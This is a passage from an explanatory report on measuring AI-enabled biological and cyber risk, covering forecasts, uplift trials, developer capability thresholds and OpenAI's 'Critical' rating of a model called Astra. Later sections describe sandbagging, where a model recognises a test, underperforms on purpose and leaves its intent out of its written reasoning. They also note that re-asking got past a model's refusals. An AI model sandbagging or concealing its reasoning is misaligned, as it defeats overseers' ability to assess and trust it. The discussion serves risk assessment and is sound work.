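Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then again assuming AI had reached various abilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists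 on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In the formula, this raises expected deaths from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test OpenAI's o3 model and found that it could already match them in April 2025.

Someone who expects a result in 2032 may imagine that an AI system able to achieve it would also be much better at everything else. When the result comes seven years early, they could reasonably worry more or decide that the test was easier than it looked. The forecasts don't show which the experts would have done, so we can't conclude that their real estimate should have been 1.5% all along.

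Experts in the study also estimated how precautions would change the risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. With stronger protection of AI models and compulsory screening of customers who order synthetic DNA or RNA, the median estimate fell to 0.4%.

In a later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the forecasts varied widely. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less, and a quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The question also covered accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, so the forecasts aren't estimates of misuse alone.

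Most of these forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory trial. After they learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates of the outbreak risk moved closer together and the median fell to 0.2%. The researchers see the narrower range as a sign of greater consensus. This partly answers the objection that experts disagree too much for their forecasts to be useful, although people who have seen each other's answers can also converge on a wrong one.

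Parry and colleagues then asked what would happen if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. The median risk estimate only roughly doubled, to 0.7%. In the formula, making a necessary step five times as likely makes the whole attack five times as likely. The smaller increase makes sense if the forecasters think much of the risk comes from accidents or people who already have the skills.

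*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses past cases and expert estimates to build a simple model of the risk from terrorists who act alone, the only kind it covers. Suppose AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and a study of the practical side of an attack also found significant help from AI. The report's online summary says the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The full report gives 0.15% to 1.0% and 12,000 deaths.

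Dividing the added deaths by the added probability shows that both versions assume an epidemic would kill well over a million people. A model that assumed 100,000 deaths per epidemic would give less than a tenth of the expected deaths for the same probabilities. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the report and arrived at similar medians, with high uncertainty.

### Using estimates that nobody can check

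Insurers can compare a model of flood damage with records of past floods, but nobody can do this for an AI-enabled catastrophe that has not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model separately and testing how much its result depends on each uncertain input. If a model simply multiplies its inputs, halving any of them halves the result, so the inputs with the widest plausible ranges most need better evidence.

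They also recommend building several models on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If the models agree, they are more trustworthy, unless they all share the same mistake. If they disagree, the modellers can look for the assumption responsible.

Two risk models may give very different figures for yearly damage even though the same precaution reduces it most in both. A developer can use that shared result to decide where to spend its safety budget, but showing that the risk is below a fixed limit requires a figure that is either accurate or too high.

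## Measuring how much AI helps a would-be attacker

Murray and colleagues relied on experts' estimates of how much AI would raise an attacker's chance of success. Researchers can also measure the effect by giving some people an AI system, withholding it from others and comparing how well the two groups do. The increase in ability that comes from having the system is called uplift.

Researchers can express uplift as a ratio or as a difference. If AI raises the share of people who complete a task from 1% to 3%, the ratio is 3 and the difference is 2 percentage points. A rise from 30% to 60% has a smaller ratio, 2, but a larger difference, 30 percentage points. Researchers need the ratio for a risk model that multiplies probabilities, and the difference to work out how many more people could do the task. AI can also save time or improve the quality of the work, and a test that records only success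 or failure won't measure either effect.

### Compared with what?

In a hypothetical study, 12% of beginners complete a laboratory task with a new AI model. How much the model helped them depends on what they would have used without it.

| What the beginners would otherwise use | Share who succeed | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2% | 6 times |
| Internet search | 6% | 2 times |
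| Last year's AI model | 8% | 1.5 times |
| The best open-weight model | 10% | 1.2 times |

All four answers are correct. The first is the least useful, since almost any attacker can search the internet. The comparison with last year's model shows what the latest release has changed. The last row matters most to a company deciding whether to withhold its model, because an attacker can download an open-weight model even if the company withholds its own.

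Researchers were already comparing AI with internet search when *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out a framework for assessing marginal risk. Uplift is how much AI increases one person's ability, whereas marginal risk is the extra harm to society after defences have had their effect. An AI model could make a fraudster much faster at writing scam emails and still add little marginal risk if spam filters catch the emails.

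Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The assessor first names the threat and the attacker, then works out how much of the harm already happens without the model, and then looks at how well society already defends against it. The fourth step is to ask what evidence there is that the model adds to the harm. The last two are to consider how easily defenders could adapt and to state the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, but stressed that this did not mean they were wrong.

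They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged that open-weight models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the same models. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but the models let people without any skill produce them, and defences were weak. The judgement on software flaws dates from February 2024, long before models like Astra, and is no longer reliable. The framework also has no step for weighing a model's benefits, so even a correct finding of low marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release it.

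### A baseline that moves

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at cyberattack. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

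The lower figure comes from 70 tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on these, four months after Opus 4.6 came out. The upper figure comes from a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break through, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than a model released seven months before it, so the headline range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations. It also warns against applying any of its results to other fields, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

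An open-weight model may help an attacker more than a closed model that scores higher, if the closed model's safeguards work. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. The open-weight models were also cheaper. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's.

If the lag stays the same, a closed model's uplift over the best open-weight one will disappear on these tasks within about half a year, even though the closed model is as capable as before. Comparing each model with its predecessor causes a similar problem. If every new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the last one, six releases will nearly triple it, though no release will look alarming on its own.

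A fixed baseline avoids this. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, much as OpenAI uses 2021 for novices. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives two assessments for each threat: the risk that the company's systems add to everyone else's, and the risk if all developers had similar models and practices. Anthropic's public explanations are less consistent. A post about its Fable 5 model described significant uplift as giving a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". If a rival's model offered the same help, Fable 5 would not provide significant uplift by that definition, but it still could when measured against the tools available in 2023.

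### How an uplift trial works

In most trials, researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat model and randomly assign them to two groups. The baseline group can use the internet, and the other group can use the internet and AI. Without random assignment, the people who chose AI might differ from the rest in ways that affect the result, such as being better with computers.

Both groups attempt the same task, and ideally the graders don't know who had AI. In a well-run trial, the researchers also register their main measure in advance, so they can't pick the most striking result afterwards. They often remove the AI models' safeguards, as developers do in other capability tests.

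### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in biology, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They all took a four-hour lesson in using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups. One group of 77 could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

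The tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the three core tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive and multiplying, assemble two rings of DNA from fragments, and get cells to produce a harmless virus used in gene therapy. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

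Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting people's chance of success by about three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

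The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, so they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The separate tasks are more informative because more people completed them. There were five, including two outside the core sequence, and the AI group had the higher success rate in four. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, which falls just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant, but leaving out people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner on average. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 stages,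 and for 21 of those stages, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage.

After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered, although it uses far more of the data. Using the same model, they estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.32 times as likely to complete all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is well below the near-tripling you would get by multiplying 1.4 by itself for the three tasks.

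The AI models of mid-2025 probably helped beginners a little in the laboratory. These results are compatible with a twofold improvement on a typical task, but very hard to reconcile with a fivefold one.

The participants' chat records suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. A beginner was unlikely to notice these errors. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more confident that it would have helped.

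### The same question on paper

Beginners gained much more from AI when the tasks involved no physical lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some problems allowed up to 13 hours of work. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models kept their safeguards, but 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed.

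Beginners with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The comparison was uneven, however, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Most people who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. They had little reason to cheat, but those without AI also had little reason to persist with a question they couldn't answer.

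The gap between 4.16 and 1.4 is only a rough guide to how much physical work limits the benefit of AI, because the first figure measures accuracy on written problems and the second measures success in a laboratory. Part of the gap may also come from how people use the models. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models alone often did better than beginners using them. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in most biology tests, in technical language that a beginner wouldn't use and may not understand.

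### Trials that developers run

Developers that want results before releasing a model rarely have eight weeks for a trial, so their trials are short and usually end in a written plan. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic asked people to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, who were given up to two days. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed no uplift trials for the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

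Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 combined this trial with other tests. The company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that calls for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with them. With groups this small, one unusually good planner can noticeably shift the average, but Anthropic used the result to justify caution, which requires weaker evidence than a claim of safety would.

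The participants in Anthropic's 2026 trials were more skilled. To test Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, the company asked biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had 16 hours. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these critical errors on average and did significantly better overall than the six who had only the internet. Ten people with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors. Ten with Claude Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6, although they had four days to use their 16 hours and the later groups had three. With ten people in each group, the difference between the two Opus models may just as well be due to chance as to the newer one being worse at this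 task. The best procedure written with Mythos Preview had two critical errors, so it would still have failed.

In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model's help and likely to work. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it, which would waste a lot of a real attacker's time.

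In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in a trial on a defensive problem, protecting rice from an engineered fungus. The trial paired six biologists with people skilled in using AI. Three were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the general teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But a random ranking of the six teams would put general teams in the first two places one time in five, so the result is little evidence that the general teams were better. No team worked without the model, so it is also unclear how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

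The same trial may be more informative about speed. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams produced them in 16 hours. Nobody timed a team without AI, but even if the estimates were several times too high, the saving would still be large.

Five teams of three used Mythos 5 to plan a biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least uplift in acquiring and producing the agent, which requires a laboratory.

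### How volunteers differ from attackers

Hong and colleagues paid volunteers by the hour to do a harmless task and forbade them to study at home. Someone who wants to make a weapon can work for years, study at any hour and ask a knowledgeable friend for help. But the volunteers had a stocked laboratory and no need to hide their work. The trial also simplified DNA assembly and left out getting the materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. AI might help more with the omitted steps than with those in the trial, or it might not help with them at all.

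Trials are also designed to measure the average participant, but one capable attacker could be enough to cause a catastrophe. In the Mythos Preview trial, the best procedure had fewer than half as many critical errors as the average one. A sample of 12 can't show what the most capable person in 10,000 would produce.

The results also arrive late. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had already moved on to Claude Opus 4.6. Developers' own trials are faster, but their results go out of date just as quickly. Anthropic has since replaced the Mythos 5 it tested in June with *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Righetti suggests running large trials about twice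 a year, with several models in each, and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model.

### What sceptics conclude, and the replies

Doubts about biological uplift predate these trials. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which people with language models were not significantly better than people with the internet at finding the information needed for a biological attack, and added that information might not be the main obstacle. The laboratory trial fits this view well. Its models included OpenAI's o3, which had already matched top virologists on written questions, yet access to the models didn't help more beginners complete the core tasks. Sceptics infer that test scores have exaggerated the danger and that the real barriers are materials and practice.

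One reply is that a trial with nine successes would probably miss a doubling, so it can't show that AI makes no difference. The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 stages suggests that AI helps at least somewhat. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models, the tools around them and people's skill in using them are improving.

Critics also object that beginners are the wrong people to study. A lack of manual skills held the volunteers back. A trained biologist already has those skills and is more likely to notice when a model is wrong, so the same advice could take her further. METR's post argues for starting pilot trials with experts now, even though experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the task is to create something new. Existing trials with experts only partly support this argument. AI saved the experts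 a lot of time, but all of the work was on paper, and the attack plans still contained errors that would have made them fail.

The sceptics have the better case about beginners using 2025 models. Their case is much weaker for trained biologists using 2026 models, because nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of either these users or these models. Meanwhile, developers are relying on the errors that people and models still make when working together. Anthropic argues that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. An independent review by MCNAIR in September 2026 found that this argument depends mostly on the model's poor strategic judgement, weak ideas and unreliable technical guidance in exercises with people. A later model could improve on all three without anyone having tested it in a laboratory.

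## Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

Laboratory trials take too long to repeat with every new model, so developers decide most cases by comparing the results of quicker tests with a capability threshold. Before anyone knows the results, developers promise to add safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. The timing matters because a finished model has cost a lot of money, and the people who want to release it have an incentive to read a borderline result favourably.

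According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and every policy METR studied for its original report in August 2024 used capability thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's.

### Where companies draw the line

OpenAI sets out two levels in its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* have similar tiers.

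| Level | What the model could do | What the company then requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | An assessment of the remaining risk before release |
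| Google DeepMind, critical level | Give enough help to add expected harm at severe scale | A safety case as well, meaning a structured argument that the system is safe enough |
| Meta, High | Contribute substantially to a catastrophic attack if released | Safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate before release |
| Meta, Critical | Contribute substantially even during development, or uniquely enable an attack if released, with no way to prevent it | Further development only if the risk is acceptable |

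OpenAI's general definitions leave much to interpretation, but its Critical level for cyberattack is more specific. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Hardened systems are those with strong protection against attack. A model also reaches this level if it can invent new attack strategies against hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

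Google DeepMind defines its critical levels by expected harm, so no test score can show directly that a model has reached one. An earlier edition, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), was easier to check. One of its two levels for cyberattack applied if a model cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less, for example from $1 million to $100,000. Under the current wording, assessors also have to estimate how many more attacks would follow and how much damage they would do, which requires a risk model and adds uncertainty. The new wording is closer to what matters, but it leaves the company more room for judgement.

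The companies also differ over which attackers their thresholds cover. Google DeepMind's critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers people with low to medium resources. Meta's threshold covers them too, along with well-resourced experts who scale up production of a known high-impact agent and groups with extensive resources that develop a new biological weapon. A model that helped only experts could therefore reach Meta's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic also considers experts, as in its argument about Mythos 5.1 and new weapons.

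Whether Meta rates a model Critical depends partly on how the company plans to release it. Meta can rate a model High if filters on its own servers would prevent an attack. The same model might be Critical if Meta planned to publish the parameters, because users could then remove any safeguards.

OpenAI's framework is the one most likely to change soon. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed to go beyond its current framework, with safeguards that cover training as well as release. By November, it had introduced safety cases and a safety review before a model can move to the next stage of development, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But it was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, as Critical. No post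 listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November has a title announcing a new framework.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, had already objected that in the 2025 version the company had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities and had written almost nothing about the tests. The lack of detail about the tests matters because a threshold is useful only if there is good evidence of whether a model has crossed it.

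### What each kind of test can show

Question sets are the quickest test to run. A developer can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon and repeat them on every version. Meta lists graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry among the abilities that would let a model help a small group of low-skilled attackers, and question sets can test for that knowledge. Guessing raises the scores, however. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 55%. A score near 25% is good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it could help an attacker, as o3's results with beginners in the laboratory showed.

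Experts can also grade longer answers, such as a complete laboratory procedure. This catches mistakes that multiple-choice questions hide, because the model has to choose the materials and order the steps without seeing a list of options. The grade is still an opinion about whether the procedure would work, since nobody carries out a dangerous procedure to check. A grader can miss an error or mark down an unusual method that would have succeeded.

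For cyberattacks, testers can often replace the opinion with a result. In an agent task, the model works with tools over many steps, and a program checks whether it reached the goal. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, works this way. It tells the model which flaw to exploit, and a model that gets its code running on the target has shown that it can exploit that flaw. An attacker would usually also have to find a flaw, get into the network and avoid detection.

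Evaluators use simulated networks to test whether a model can link those stages together. The UK AI Security Institute uses one with 32 steps, which it also used to compare open-weight and closed models. Reliability matters a great deal in a sequence that long. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step, the steps are independent, and it has to stop after its first failure.

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
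|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

A tester who counted only complete attacks would see almost no successes from the first model and might be alarmed by the third, although their success rates at each step differ by nine percentage points. Counting completed steps gives earlier warning. Real models can retry a failed step, and because some steps are much harder than others, a model may get stuck at the same place every time.

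A simulated attack is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies if nobody is defending the network or if the designers have guaranteed a way through. Giving the model less information makes the test more realistic. Dragos, an industrial security company, put one of OpenAI's models on a mock power plant network with almost no information. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), the model identified which systems controlled the plant's equipment and found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages data for the plant's protective relays, the devices that cut the power when something goes wrong. This shows that a model can do some of the reconnaissance for an attack without a map of the network, but not that this model could have damaged the plant.

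### Getting the model's best performance

The result of any of these tests depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's full ability. This work, called elicitation, can include improving the model's instructions, giving it tools, letting it reason for longer or training it further. Testers who do it badly will usually understate the risk, because a model that fails to produce a working exploit might have succeeded with different tools.

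Computing budget is one of the easiest parts of elicitation to overlook. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a hacking task. Testers who give it one try will report a 5% success rate. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can pay for 20 tries has a 64% chance of at least one success, and with 100 tries success is nearly certain. Attempts often aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a task may fail in the same way each time. Extra attempts are more useful in hacking than in biology, because a hacker finds out almost at once whether an exploit worked, while a failed experiment can waste weeks.

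A hacking score is therefore a poor guide to an attacker's chances unless the testers also report the budget. Knowing how much the model gets done for the money also helps. OpenAI found that, on a set of recent software flaws, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model generates). If tokens cost the same for both models, a fixed budget would buy many more attempts with Astra, so comparing success rates per attempt would understate its advantage.

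Further training can reveal still more ability. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym and Astra 42.4%, according to ENTER.CO's *GPT-6 Cyber*. Astra's refusals could explain some of that gap, but Help Net Security reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Cyber was better on most cybersecurity tasks, including those Astra didn't refuse. The specialised training evidently made the model both better at hacking and more willing to do it. An attacker couldn't repeat this with Astra unless they stole its parameters or OpenAI let customers train it, but anyone with the money and skill can try it with an open-weight model.

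When testing a model's abilities, Meta aims for "maximum elicitation", but it uses the tools and surrounding software available in the planned release. That is reasonable while the model stays on Meta's servers, and much less so if someone steals the parameters, because the thief can connect the model to any software. Google DeepMind tries to anticipate the systems people are likely to build with its models. It also acknowledges that others may put significantly more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the model's risks.

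### The argument that a model is not capable enough

When a model does badly on the tests, the developer can argue that it is safe to release without special safeguards. This inability argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The tests cover the skills that the harm requires.
2. The testers got at least as much out of the model as an attacker could.
3. The model failed.
4. Therefore, the model can't give an attacker serious help.

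Developers rely heavily on this argument. Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as an acceptable risk "because it should not possess the capabilities required". Meta considers a model of moderate or lower risk safe to release broadly without specific safeguards against the catastrophic attacks on its list.

The tests can only cover attacks that someone has thought of, and Meta admits it can't claim to have anticipated every attack. The tests can also miss a necessary part of a familiar attack. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues found that hacking tests often neglected the attacker's need to stay hidden.

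A failed capability test rules out serious help from a model only for attackers who have no other way past the step it failed. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm, so a model that lacks any of them should fall below the level. But an attacker may be able to supply the missing ability. For example, a trained biologist doesn't need an AI model to explain sterile technique, so a model that explains it badly could still be dangerous in her hands.

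The second premise is hard to defend because attackers have more time than testers and can use techniques discovered after the tests. Developers respond by testing versions of the model that don't refuse requests and by leaving a safety buffer below the threshold. The size of the buffer is partly a guess because it has to allow for techniques that don't exist yet.

Even the third premise needs more evidence than it appears to. If testers make 300 independent attempts at a task and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time. But with a 1% success rate, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that an attacker making 300 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 17,500 failures in a row. They can reduce this number by studying how the model fails. If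 it never completes the second of ten stages, they can tell that it is far from succeeding without making thousands of attempts.

A model that recognises a test might also underperform on purpose, perhaps because its training has led it to predict that a high score will bring restrictions. In 2025, OpenAI said it was developing threat models and tests for this behaviour, known as sandbagging. Meta treats the ability to recognise tests and adapt to them as dangerous in itself. ENTER.CO reported that Fouad Matin, who leads OpenAI's work on cyber preparedness, said at GPT-6 Cyber's launch that models recognising tests and changing their behaviour remained a concern.

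Testers can look for signs of sandbagging in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI notes that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. A model that leaves out its intention could sandbag without leaving a trace in its reasoning. Meta has promised to disclose evidence that training may have caused a model to obscure its reasoning, so readers would at least know when to trust this check less. Sandbagging doesn't cast doubt on successes, though, because a model can't fake a working exploit.

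Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a model that fails at the whole task can still help with part of it. An experienced virologist might have corrected the two critical errors in the best procedure written with Mythos Preview and still saved months of work. To measure such partial help, developers need to test people and models together, as the trials with volunteers do.

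These objections matter little for a model that can barely write a working program, because no plausible technique or human partner would make it dangerous. The objections become serious as models start to pass some of the tests, since the developer then has to rely on the few remaining failures to argue that the model isn't dangerous. OpenAI could no longer make that argument for Astra.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

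On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and internal evaluations carried out over the previous few days. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI tightened its internal controls because it was no longer confident that Astra fell below the Critical level, although it had not shown that Astra met either condition for that level. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Claude Opus 4.

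Over the next 25 days, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. Because the flaws were already public, Astra might have seen descriptions of them, or even working exploits, during training. This problem, called contamination, can make a model look more capable than it is. The test also didn't measure whether Astra could find new flaws, which the first condition requires.

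OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. These flaws were disclosed more recently, so they were less likely to be in Astra's training data. Astra still got its own code running on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which contamination can't easily explain because there was no published answer to learn from.

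The evidence that most closely matched the threshold's wording came from tests in which experts directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that started when someone opened a web page file. The attack escaped the sandbox, which is meant to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the system.

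On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Its published results clearly support the claim that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. They give weaker support for the claim that it can do so in "many" systems, since OpenAI described expert-led attacks on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also didn't explain in the announcement how much the experts steered Astra, although the threshold requires the model to work without human intervention.

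Irregular, an outside AI security company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit high-impact flaws across a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular still concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

The two sets of results may not conflict. There is no agreed measure of how hardened a target is, so "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than the one OpenAI used. OpenAI's evidence also bears mainly on the first condition, finding and exploiting new flaws, while Irregular's result counts more against the second, which requires a complete attack on a hardened target. A model needs to meet only one of the conditions. On the published evidence, OpenAI was right to treat Astra as Critical, though someone who read "many hardened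 real-world critical systems" strictly could have asked for more tests.

Results from GPT-6 Cyber later provided some of that breadth. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. It had also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra with extra training, and it worked alongside researchers, so these results are indirect evidence about Astra itself and better evidence of what someone could have made from Astra's parameters.

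### When models reach the top of the scale

ExploitBench had another problem once Astra scored 100%. The test was saturated, meaning that even a far more capable model couldn't score higher. Some of Irregular's shorter tasks had the same problem. On simulated network attacks, Astra succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94% of the time. On finding and exploiting flaws, the scores were 100% and 85%. Irregular's evasion tasks are far from saturated but showed almost no progress, with 52% for Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaging the three groups would hide the saturation in the first two and the lack of much improvement in the third.

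When models all succeed on a test, developers can replace its tasks with newer or harder ones, as OpenAI did with the 20 V8 flaws. They can also keep the tasks and compare how much computing each model needs to complete them. A saturated test may still be useful for a weaker model, since failure on easy tasks is informative.

ExploitGym is still hard enough to distinguish models. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. But the highest achievable score may be well below 100%. If the 198 tasks (out of 898) that OpenAI's models had never solved by August were all impossible, and OpenAI used the same tasks in November, a perfect model would score about 78%. A developer who waits for scores to approach 100% might therefore never notice that the test had stopped distinguishing models.

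Testing on real software has no known maximum score, because nobody knows how many flaws Firefox has left. It also makes models harder to compare, because Mozilla fixes the flaws that one model finds before the next model is tested. If the next model finds only 40 flaws, it could be less capable than GPT-6 Cyber, or more capable but with fewer flaws left to find. Testers could give both models an old copy of the browser, but once the flaws are public, contamination becomes a problem again because models may have seen them in training.

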